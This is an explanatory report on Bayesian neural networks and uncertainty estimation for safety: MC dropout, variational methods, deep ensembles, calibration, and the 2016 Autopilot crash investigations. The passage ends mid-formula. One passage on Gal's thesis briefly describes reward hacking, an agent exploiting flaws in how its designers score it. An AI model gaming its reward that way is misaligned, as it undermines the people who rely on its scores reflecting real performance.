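# Why Bayesian neural networks never became standard in deployed safety practice

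## What a Bayesian neural network is and what it was meant to add

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of one fixed value for each, and uses Bayes' rule to update that distribution as data come in. The distribution adds a measure of how well the training data determine an answer, so that a user can tell a well-supported prediction from a guess. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the method in the early 1990s on networks that were tiny by today's standards. Approximations that needed less computation appeared after 2015, and many researchers expected these uncertainty estimates to become a standard safety feature of self-driving cars, medical software and eventually AI in general. That did not happen, partly for technical reasons and partly because of what people came to think AI safety required.

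### One setting of the weights

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a network can have anywhere from dozens to billions of them. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on examples with known answers. It ends with one value for each weight, and every later prediction uses only those values.

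A classifier's final step, called the softmax, turns one raw score per class into numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three dog breeds become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These look like probabilities, and people tend to read the top one as the model's confidence.

*The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of a doctoral thesis that did much to revive the subject (Gal, 2016), explains why that reading is wrong. If a user uploads a photograph of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds, the softmax still has to divide a total probability of 1 among the breeds, because "cat" is not one of the classes. Nothing in training constrained the raw scores for such a picture, and they may well be large. If the scores above are tripled to 6, 3 and 0, the top breed gets a probability of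 0.95. Gal sketches the same effect in a two-class problem, where a point far from all the training data gets probability 1 for one class because the fitted curve keeps rising beyond the data.

### Averaging over networks

Many settings of the weights can explain the same set of dog photographs about equally well. Ordinary training picks one and discards the rest. The Bayesian treatment keeps them all and grades them by plausibility, using Bayes' rule:

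p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here w stands for all the weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights that the designer assumes before seeing any data. Gal's second chapter, *The Language of Uncertainty*, notes that designers often choose a standard bell curve for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the known answers in the training data. The posterior, p(w | D), is the distribution over weights after taking the training data into account. The term p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it scales the posterior so that its total is 1.

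To predict an answer y for a new input x, one averages over all these networks:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The term p(y | x, w) is the prediction of a network with weights w, and p(w | D) determines how much that prediction counts. The integral combines the predictions over every possible setting of the weights to give the Bayesian model average.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that ordinary training is a special case of this formula that puts all the posterior probability on the single best setting. If the true posterior is nearly that narrow, averaging changes almost nothing. They argue for averaging because modern networks have far more freedom than the data can constrain, so quite different settings fit the data well and still give different answers elsewhere. The plausible networks agree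 on dogs because the training photographs forced them to, but they may disagree on the cat. Such disagreement would provide the warning that the single softmax output failed to give. Whether the networks disagree, and by how much, depends on the prior and on how well the posterior can be approximated.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. Linear regression has an exact formula, but networks with non-linear layers generally don't. Trying every combination of weight values on a grid is also impractical, because the integral has one dimension per weight. One of Neal's test networks had two inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, which makes 82 weights. Trying ten values for each would mean evaluating 10^82 networks.

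We can avoid computing p(D) by sampling networks roughly in proportion to their posterior probability and averaging their outputs. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* does this with a sampler that moves through the space of weights and compares the probability of each new setting with that of the last, so p(D) cancels out. With 82 weights and 200 training examples, one run needed 500,000 gradient calculations over the full training set and took about four hours on a machine of the time. The averaged prediction had a slightly lower test error than any that Neal obtained by conventional training. The sampled outputs also varied more for inputs outside the region of the training data, which is the behaviour we would want in the cat example, though Neal showed it only on a toy problem about the position of a robot arm.

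*The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used a less demanding method, a simple approximation to the integral that moderated the outputs of the single most probable classifier and improved its performance. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1994) identified two difficulties: the prior over weights has no obvious relation to anything people know, and the integration is very demanding. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes the choice of prior as under-examined and the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks. More approximations became available in the years between. Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, MC dropout runs one network many times with units randomly switched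 off, and a deep ensemble averages several networks trained separately from different random starts.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, measured in bits

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. It makes up most of the uncertainty about a blurred photograph of a common breed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. It should make up most of the uncertainty about a sharp photograph of a breed missing from the training set.

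The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one chooses to measure. Henning (2026) illustrates this with a coin toss in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The result is 50/50 and the uncertainty aleatoric for someone who does not measure the throw, but if they do measure it, physics determines the result and the only uncertainty left is ignorance of the physics, which data can remove. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

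Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. The base-2 logarithm, which *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) also uses, gives the result in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) split the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the sampled networks' individual predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, and it measures how much the networks disagree. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains as the drop in uncertainty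 about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters.

Suppose the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, and each sampled network outputs a probability of "yes".

| Outputs of the sampled networks | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
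| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every row, so a doctor who saw only that number could not tell the rows apart. In the first row, the networks all rate the scan as ambiguous, and more training data of the same kind would probably not help. In the second row, each network's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but the predictions conflict. The training data do not establish which prediction is right, and more data could. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Half the networks lean towards a tumour and half against, yet the epistemic figure is small because each prediction is also uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism, that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when the networks give diffuse but distinct predictions.

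Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise is useful in practice. They trained small Bayesian networks, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on problems where the noise level varied across inputs, and used an uncertainty measure to choose which data to collect next. After 150 rounds on a simulated control task, the log-likelihood on held-out data (higher is better) was 1.18 when they chose data by epistemic uncertainty and 0.57 when they used total uncertainty. On another problem the results were almost level, at −2.04 and −2.06, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. The split therefore helps when noise and epistemic uncertainty are high in different places. It also depended on how good the approximation was. Their preferred method gave a split close to that of slow, careful sampling, but ordinary variational inference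 did not.

### From a number to a decision

An uncertainty estimate is of little use for safety unless it is calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include about 80 correct ones. The paper measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by bin size. If 60 predictions at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, and 40 predictions at 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the expected calibration error is 0.06.

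Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern one of 110 layers. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues connect this overconfidence with larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that hold weights down in training). In their account, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the error measure by pushing confidence up. Wilson and Izmailov say the fundamental cause is neglect of epistemic uncertainty, because one network is chosen when many fit the data. A developer who accepts the first explanation might simply rescale the outputs after training, but if the second is right, rescaling leaves the cause in place and the developer needs the model average. Both explanations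 can be partly true, and they are hard to tell apart on familiar data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives into its first snowstorm. Calibration is always relative to a particular population of inputs, so a model that is well calibrated on last year's scans may not be on this year's. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. The Bayesian approach promised most here, because disagreement among networks should grow as inputs move away from the training data, without anyone having to list the possible surprises beforehand.

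When a system is highly uncertain, the natural response is to hand the case to a human. A developer sets an uncertainty threshold, the system decides the cases below it, and a person decides the rest. Lowering the threshold reduces the machine's errors but gives people more work. Guo and colleagues suggested passing uncertain diagnoses to doctors and having cars rely more on other sensors when a detection network is unsure. Gal cites the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which a low-level component failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky, and suggests that a system able to identify its uncertainty could have alerted the driver. This is conjecture, because an uncertainty estimate would have helped only if it had been high for that image and had come early enough for the driver to react.

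Handing a decision to a person does not always require a Bayesian network. Henning describes a factory camera that cannot tell dust from an impurity. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so more labels will not remove it, but a worker can turn the part round and look again. A well-calibrated confidence score from a single network would be enough for cases like this. The stronger argument for a distribution over weights is that a single network can be confidently wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

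### What counts as standard

This report counts a method as standard in deployed safety practice if a safety standard or a regulator requires it, or if developers of systems in service routinely report using it. Research papers, software libraries and pilot projects do not count. Neither does a general duty to monitor a model's confidence, because a developer could meet that duty with one network and a threshold. The test will miss companies that use an ensemble in a product without disclosing it. Some probably do, but a regulator or a hospital cannot rely on a safeguard it has not been told about.

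## 2015 to 2017: the promise of cheap uncertainty

Neal's sampler took about four hours on a network of 82 weights. By 2015 even a simple network for reading handwritten digits could have over two million weights, and researchers who wanted to estimate its uncertainty needed a method that fitted into their existing training. Two proposals from that year seemed to offer one. By 2017 a group at Cambridge was recommending Bayesian networks for every component of a self-driving car.

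### A bell curve for every weight

Variational inference replaces the averaging problem with a search. The designer picks a family of simple distributions over the weights, q(w | θ), and looks for the settings θ that bring q closest to the true posterior, p(w | D). The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w | θ) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

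Nobody knows the true posterior, so this distance looks impossible to compute. Bayes' rule splits it into more manageable parts:

KL[q(w | θ) ‖ p(w | D)] = KL[q(w | θ) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The troublesome term, log p(D), is the same whatever θ is, so the search can ignore it. That leaves the objective that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, set out to minimise:

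F(D, θ) = KL[q(w | θ) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The KL term penalizes distance from the prior, and the other term rewards fitting the training data. Blundell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, gave each weight its own bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a curve identical to the prior has no penalty. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82, and narrowing it to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.31. Training will narrow the curve only if the extra precision improves the fit by more than the difference, about 1.5. The curves therefore stay wide for weights that the data barely constrain, which makes the outputs vary from one draw of the weights to the next.

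Each training step of Bayes by Backprop draws a random number ε for every weight from a standard bell curve and sets the weight to w = μ + σε. The network processes a batch of examples with these weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight affects the error, then gives a gradient, which a little extra arithmetic turns into adjustments for both μ and σ. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and each step took about twice as long as a step of dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units.

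Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, the test error was 1.88% with ordinary training, 1.36% with dropout and 1.32% with Bayes by Backprop. The advantage over dropout was four of the 10,000 test digits, and it depended on the prior. With a single bell curve as the prior, the error was 2.04%, worse than ordinary training. The 1.32% result used a mixture of a wide bell curve and a very narrow one. The researchers chose the widths by trying several on held-out digits, so in practice the prior was a tuned setting and hardly reflected anyone's beliefs about the weights.

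The evidence about uncertainty itself was thinner. On a one-dimensional curve, the method's error bars widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network's shrank to zero. In a game built from a mushroom catalogue, an agent gained 5 points for eating an edible mushroom and lost 35 points half the time it ate a poisonous one. An agent that drew weights from q before each choice experimented from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. An agent that always followed its best current estimate ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. Neither test measured calibration on realistic data. Blundell and colleagues also acknowledged that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty.

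### Dropout as an approximate posterior

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), first circulated in 2015, considered the doubled parameter count and slower training prohibitive, given that performance did not improve. It argued that many networks already contained an approximate posterior that their owners were not using.

Their starting point was dropout, which engineers used to stop networks from memorising the training data. For every training example, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Users normally switched it off once training was over. The loss that training minimises is

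L = (1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

N is the number of training examples, and E measures the difference between the correct answer yₙ and the output ŷₙ of the thinned-out network. Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offsets of layer i. The number λ sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The derivation first moves the randomness from the units to the weights. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing the column of weights that carries its output to the next layer. A network under dropout is therefore one draw from a distribution over weight matrices:

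Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each entry of zᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the matrix Mᵢ, and diag(zᵢ) multiplies each of its columns by 0 or 1. A layer with 50 columns gives 2⁵⁰ possible networks, all built from the same Mᵢ. Gal and Ghahramani use the distribution over these networks as their q.

They then ask which Mᵢ brings q closest to a true posterior. Their Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions, which they approximate by a network of finite size with a prior over its weights. The objective has the same two parts as that of Blundell and colleagues:

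−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)]

To estimate the integral, they draw one random set of weights for each training example, which is what dropout does anyway. The KL term comes down, approximately, to a penalty on squared weights. For this step Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in the paper's separate appendix, replace the exact zeros with narrow bell curves, so that each column follows a mixture of one curve centred on zero and one centred on its trained values. Dividing everything by τN gives

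L = (1/N) Σ [−log p(yₙ | xₙ, ŵₙ) / τ] + Σ [(pᵢl² / 2τN) ‖Mᵢ‖² + (l² / 2τN) ‖mᵢ‖²]

Here ŵₙ is the random draw for the nth example, mᵢ holds the offsets, τ is the precision (1 divided by the variance of the noise in the data), and l sets how strongly the prior pulls weights towards zero. With E = −log p / τ and weight decay λ = pl² / 2τN, this is the dropout loss again. On this reading, anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had unintentionally carried out variational inference.

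Getting the uncertainty out requires only that dropout stay on after training. The network processes the same input T times with fresh random zeros, and the average of the outputs approximates the Bayesian model average. For a single numerical output, the variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ]²

The term 1/τ is the noise, and the rest of the variance is the spread between passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four passes put an obstacle at 29, 31, 30 and 30 metres, and 1/τ is 1. The mean is 30 and the variance is 1.5. If the passes instead give 10, 50, 20 and 40 metres, the mean is still 30 but the variance is 251, a standard deviation of about 16 metres. With dropout off, the network would output roughly 30 metres in both cases.

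### What the dropout experiments measured

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on part of a record of about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them extrapolate. Far beyond the data, an ordinary dropout network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. MC dropout also predicted poorly, but with wide error bars. Their width depended on the non-linear function between layers. With one common choice (ReLU), the bars kept growing with distance from the data, while with another (tanh), they stayed bounded. An engineer who picked the function for speed or accuracy would also unintentionally determine how much the error bars widened on unfamiliar inputs.

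For images, they showed a small network trained on MNIST a digit 1 at twelve successive angles of rotation. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. At the angles where it answered 5, the softmax outputs from 100 passes were spread very widely, so the disagreement among them would have exposed the error. The example illustrates the method clearly, but it is limited to one digit.

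The numerical comparison used very small networks on ten regression datasets, which had between 308 and 515,345 examples. On all ten, MC dropout had a better log-likelihood than both an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, a rival approximation. On Boston house prices, MC dropout scored −2.46, probabilistic backpropagation −2.57 and the variational method −2.90. Gal and Ghahramani also tested their network on this dataset with the dropout probability set to zero. This plain network had no distribution over its weights, but its score of −2.59 almost matched that of probabilistic backpropagation, a specialised Bayesian method. Adding the random passes improved the plain network's score by 0.13.

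"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" also tested the method on a simulated agent that learned to collect rewards in a small two-dimensional world. The agent reached a given reward level after 25 batches of training when it used a random dropout pass to choose each action, compared with 175 for the usual method of taking a purely random action some of the time. Faster learning is useful, but it is weak evidence about safety, since any sensible source of variety in the agent's choices helps exploration.

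Gal and Ghahramani expected the repeated passes to take no extra time, because a computer could run them in parallel. Researchers soon questioned whether the spread between passes behaved like posterior uncertainty. At first, though, the method had a derivation and good scores on small problems, and it could be implemented in a few lines of code.

### From error bars to a safety proposal

Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis argued for dropout on safety grounds. He suggested that earlier Bayesian networks had not caught on in deep learning because they were impractical. In his view, a tool that people would use had to work with large models and datasets, require no changes to established network designs, and be simple enough to explain to non-experts. Dropout met these conditions, so existing networks could provide uncertainty estimates "for free".

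He made clear that he was using "AI safety" in an unusual sense. Most work under that name, he wrote, concerned agents that learn by trial and error, and problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its designers score it. He was concerned with models trained on labelled examples, whose wrong answers could endanger people. A diagnostic program might guess at an unusual scan and sway the doctor. Software in a nuclear power plant or a trading firm might issue a damaging command. He suggested passing uncertain cases to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model.

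An uncertainty estimate is a natural remedy for mistakes of that kind, but it helps much less against reward hacking. Disagreement between dropout passes indicates that the training data do not settle an answer. But an agent that has exploited a flawed score thousands of times has plenty of data about the exploit, so its dropout passes may agree completely.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking and distribution shift among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). For distribution shift, they assumed that few or no labels would be available after deployment. They wanted a model to often perform well on the new inputs and to detect when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. For instance, a cleaning robot trained in factories should not confidently use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash a pet with soap.

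This was close to what Gal was offering, but Amodei and colleagues did not present Bayesian networks as the answer. They cited MC dropout under a different problem, safe exploration, as a way to estimate uncertainty in an agent's predictions of reward. Their discussion of shift focused on misspecification, where none of the models under consideration matches reality. They thought very flexible networks might reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Bayesian neural networks have the same problem because the posterior divides probability only among the networks the designer allowed, and if those all share a blind spot, they can all give the same wrong answer.

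Amodei and colleagues proposed testing any solution to the problem by training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence stayed calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if its accuracy fell. If a single method worked across speech, vision and text, there would be grounds for trusting it on new inputs. They also pointed out that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a system that must act quickly may have no time to consult anyone and needs a safe action to fall back on. They knew of no work that had combined such fallback policies with methods for detecting when a model's inputs differed from its training data.

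### Uncertainty for every pixel

A 2015 system called Bayesian SegNet had already applied MC dropout to photographs of roads and rooms. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, went on to compare epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. They trained networks to label every pixel of a scene as road, tree, car and so on, and to estimate the distance to every pixel. MC dropout with 50 passes supplied the epistemic uncertainty. For the aleatoric part, they had the network output its own noise estimate s, the logarithm of the variance, next to each prediction. In its simplest form the loss per pixel is

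½ e^(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s

If the error at some pixel is 2, the loss is 2.0 when the network predicts a variance of 1 and 1.19 when it predicts a variance of 4. Predicting high variance everywhere does not minimize the loss, because the ½s term, half the log of the variance, then raises the loss on easy pixels. The network thus learns where images are ambiguous without ambiguity labels, and it produces the estimate in a single pass.

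The gains in accuracy were small. On CamVid, a set of road scenes, the score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with the noise estimate, 67.2% with MC dropout and 67.5% with both. Kendall and Gal concluded that modelling aleatoric uncertainty matters more with large datasets, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. When they discarded the most uncertain pixels, either measure on its own improved accuracy about equally well, so on familiar images the noise estimate did nearly everything that MC dropout did, with less computation.

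Their case for epistemic uncertainty relied on unfamiliar images. They trained networks to estimate depth on all or part of Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured distances, and tested them on either Make3D or NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
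| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell as the training set grew and rose on the indoor photographs, while aleatoric variance hardly moved. This matches the theory and suggests that MC dropout can detect distribution shift. But it would be hard to choose a threshold for an alarm. The network trained on all the data had a lower epistemic variance on unfamiliar rooms (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar scenes (7.73), so a threshold that suited one would fail on the other. The numbers are also averages over all the pixels in a changed dataset, whereas a driver needs a warning about one strange object in an otherwise ordinary street. For single objects, Kendall and Gal gave only visual examples, such as higher uncertainty around people, who were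 rare in the training images.

The method could also be slow. Kendall and Gal's network processed an image in 150 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Memory limits made it hard to run the passes in parallel, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, which would be 7.5 seconds per image. Designs with dropout only in the last few layers could avoid most of this delay, since only those layers need repeating. For other designs, the passes took extra time, contrary to expectation. Kendall and Gal wrote that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty and left a real-time method for future research.

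### A Bayesian car

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) made the most ambitious proposal of the period. It described a self-driving car's software as three layers in sequence: perception identifies the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and a decision layer picks the car's next movement. If the perception layer passes on only its best guess, a small error in that guess can lead to a crash.

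Their example is a car approaching a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn left across its path. Perception detects the other car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. In a conventional system, the prediction layer receives "not turning" as a fact, so the car carries on. In the Bayesian system, perception may make the same mistake, but it also passes on its uncertainty. Suppose it gives a 40% probability that the indicator is on, and that cars turn 90% of the time with the indicator on and 2% of the time with it off. The prediction layer then calculates the probability of a turn as 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 37%, and the decision layer slows the car. If perception had rounded the 40% down to "off", the prediction layer would have used 2%.

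McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to use Bayesian deep learning, so that uncertainties could pass through the whole chain and engineers could train all of it together. They doubted that ensembles would work, because the uncertainties from such techniques might not combine meaningfully. They gave no experiment to support this, and the junction example is hypothetical.

The example supports passing on probabilities instead of verdicts, but a single well-calibrated network that reported 40% for the indicator would produce the same 37%. A distribution over weights helps only if the single network is wrongly confident that the indicator is off and the average over networks is not. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens.

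McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on predicting a scene from uncertain inputs, and thought it could be extremely hard to do in real time. Passing samples from layer to layer was possible but too limited for real-time use, and nobody had a good compact substitute. Existing approximations could understate uncertainty, and nobody knew how the errors of several approximate components would add up. They also noted that a planner designed only to avoid collisions would never move the car, so the system had to weigh uncertainty against progress towards its destination. They had proposed a research programme, and a manufacturer could not yet have built the system they described.

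### The crash behind the argument

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry that was turning left across the road. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Gal's thesis, Kendall and Gal, and McAllister and colleagues all cited the crash as motivation for their work and attributed it to software that mistook the white trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal wrote that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the crash.

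All of them cite the investigation by NHTSA (2017), the US regulator of vehicle safety, but its closing report doesn't mention a bright sky. The report instead explains the failure to brake by how the system was designed. Emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera system identified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer did not count as a true target. The radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and through the 2016 models none had designed emergency braking for traffic crossing the car's path. NHTSA found no defect because the system had worked as designed.

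The researchers' argument is partly right. The side of a trailer is unfamiliar input to a camera system built mainly to recognize the backs of vehicles, so it should raise epistemic uncertainty, although nobody tested whether it would have done so in that system. But even high uncertainty would not have applied the brakes by itself, because the system required two sensors to agree that there was a target. The designers would have needed a new rule, such as slowing down whenever the camera system's uncertainty about something ahead was high. That rule might have caused the false braking they had designed the system to avoid, since the uncertainty maps in the vision experiments also showed high uncertainty at the edges of ordinary objects and in the distance.

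An uncertainty estimate could more plausibly have helped by triggering a warning to the driver. NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds, during which the driver did nothing. A loud alarm in the first two or three seconds might have saved him. With 50 passes at Kendall and Gal's speed, the first uncertainty estimate would have arrived after 7.5 seconds. At 74 miles per hour, the last speed the driver had set, the car would have travelled nearly 250 metres by then. A faster approximation could have solved this, but the alarm would also have had to be rare enough on ordinary journeys for drivers to take it seriously.

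The US National Transportation Safety Board emphasized other causes. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on the automation. The board added that the automation's design had contributed by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer warned against. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the board also found that the system was neither designed nor able to identify the crossing lorry.

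A perception uncertainty signal alone would therefore probably not have changed the outcome. It would have needed a fast enough computer, a tolerable rate of false alarms and a braking or warning system designed to respond to it. Simpler measures address the causes that the investigators named. Tesla said its steering function was meant for highways with a central divider, but the software let drivers use it on any road. A map-based restriction to those highways would not have needed an uncertainty estimate. In September 2016 Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers, and those who ignored repeated warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the journey. In 2019, however, another Tesla hit a crossing lorry at 69 miles per hour in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB again found that the driver had not braked.

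## 2016 to 2019: simpler methods do as well or better

From 2016, researchers tested whether the spread of MC dropout's predictions behaved like posterior uncertainty, and compared MC dropout with simpler methods not derived from Bayesian methods. Averaging a few separately trained networks usually gave better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout. On data similar to the training data, fitting a single parameter after training removed most of the miscalibration.

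### Repeated observations

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as observations accumulate. In 2016 Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected that MC dropout does not ensure this. The spread between passes depends on the dropout rate, which the designer fixes, and the size of the weights, which training sets to minimise the average error. Repeating every example in the data a thousand times does not change that average, so the spread does not shrink.

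Suppose a network estimates the distance to a parked car from repeated sensor readings that average 10 metres, with a noise standard deviation of 1 metre. The network's input is always the same, and its last layer adds up 100 units that each contribute a weight m. On each pass, dropout switches off each unit with probability one half. The average squared error is lowest when m = 10/50.5, or about 0.198, which gives predictions across passes a mean of 9.9 metres and a standard deviation of 0.99 metres. These values don't depend on the number of readings.

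If a Bayesian began with almost no idea of the distance, their estimate would have a standard deviation of about 1/√n metres after n readings, which is 0.5 after 4 readings, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. The dropout standard deviation stays at 0.99 however many readings there are. It would double if the car were 20 metres away, even though the readings were no noisier.

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated the objection as a lemma: for any network and any loss, duplicating the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admitted that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since real datasets seldom consist of copies. Adding different examples can change the weights and reduce the spread, as happened in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, but nothing makes the spread shrink at the rate the evidence justifies.

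Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agreed that a fixed rate was a defect and thanked Osband for discussions that led to their work. Their remedy was to learn the rate during training. Let p be the probability of switching a unit off. For a layer with K units and weight matrix M, they add to the average error on the data a term that is, up to constants,

(1/N) × [ (l²(1 − p) / 2) ‖M‖² − K × H(p) ], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

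As before, N is the number of examples and l sets how strongly the prior pulls weights towards zero. H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes towards dropping half the units. As N grows, the term has less influence, and the errors that dropout causes push p towards zero.

A unit that is either on or off gives training no gradient for p. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the switch with a smooth approximation:

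z = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. If p = 0.2, then u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001, which leaves the unit on. With the same p, u = 0.9 gives a z of 0.9997, which turns the unit almost completely off.

The learned dropout rates fell as the amount of data grew, as they should, but not very far. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. The rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On the CamVid road scenes, learning the rates raised the overlap score from 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate to 67.4% and improved calibration. On nine small regression datasets, learned dropout had a slightly better average rank among four methods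 than hand-tuned dropout, 2.44 against 2.56, but only after an extra step that re-estimated the noise. The clearest benefit was convenience, because searching for good rates by hand could add weeks to the development of a large vision model. Osband and colleagues noted that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but doesn't guarantee how quickly or how closely it approaches the exact answer.

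### Five networks instead of one

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced a method that used neither a prior nor a posterior and needed hardly any change to ordinary training. Blundell had helped invent Bayes by Backprop a year earlier.

Each network in a deep ensemble outputs a probability distribution, using the usual softmax for classification or a mean and a variance for a numerical answer. Training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Most classifiers already use one such rule, the log-likelihood.

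The developer then trains several networks, five by default, on the whole dataset. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Older ensemble methods trained each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made deep networks worse. The developer can also train on altered copies of the inputs, with each value shifted by 1% of its range in whichever direction increases the error.

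For a new input, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. For numerical answers from M networks, the combined mean and variance are

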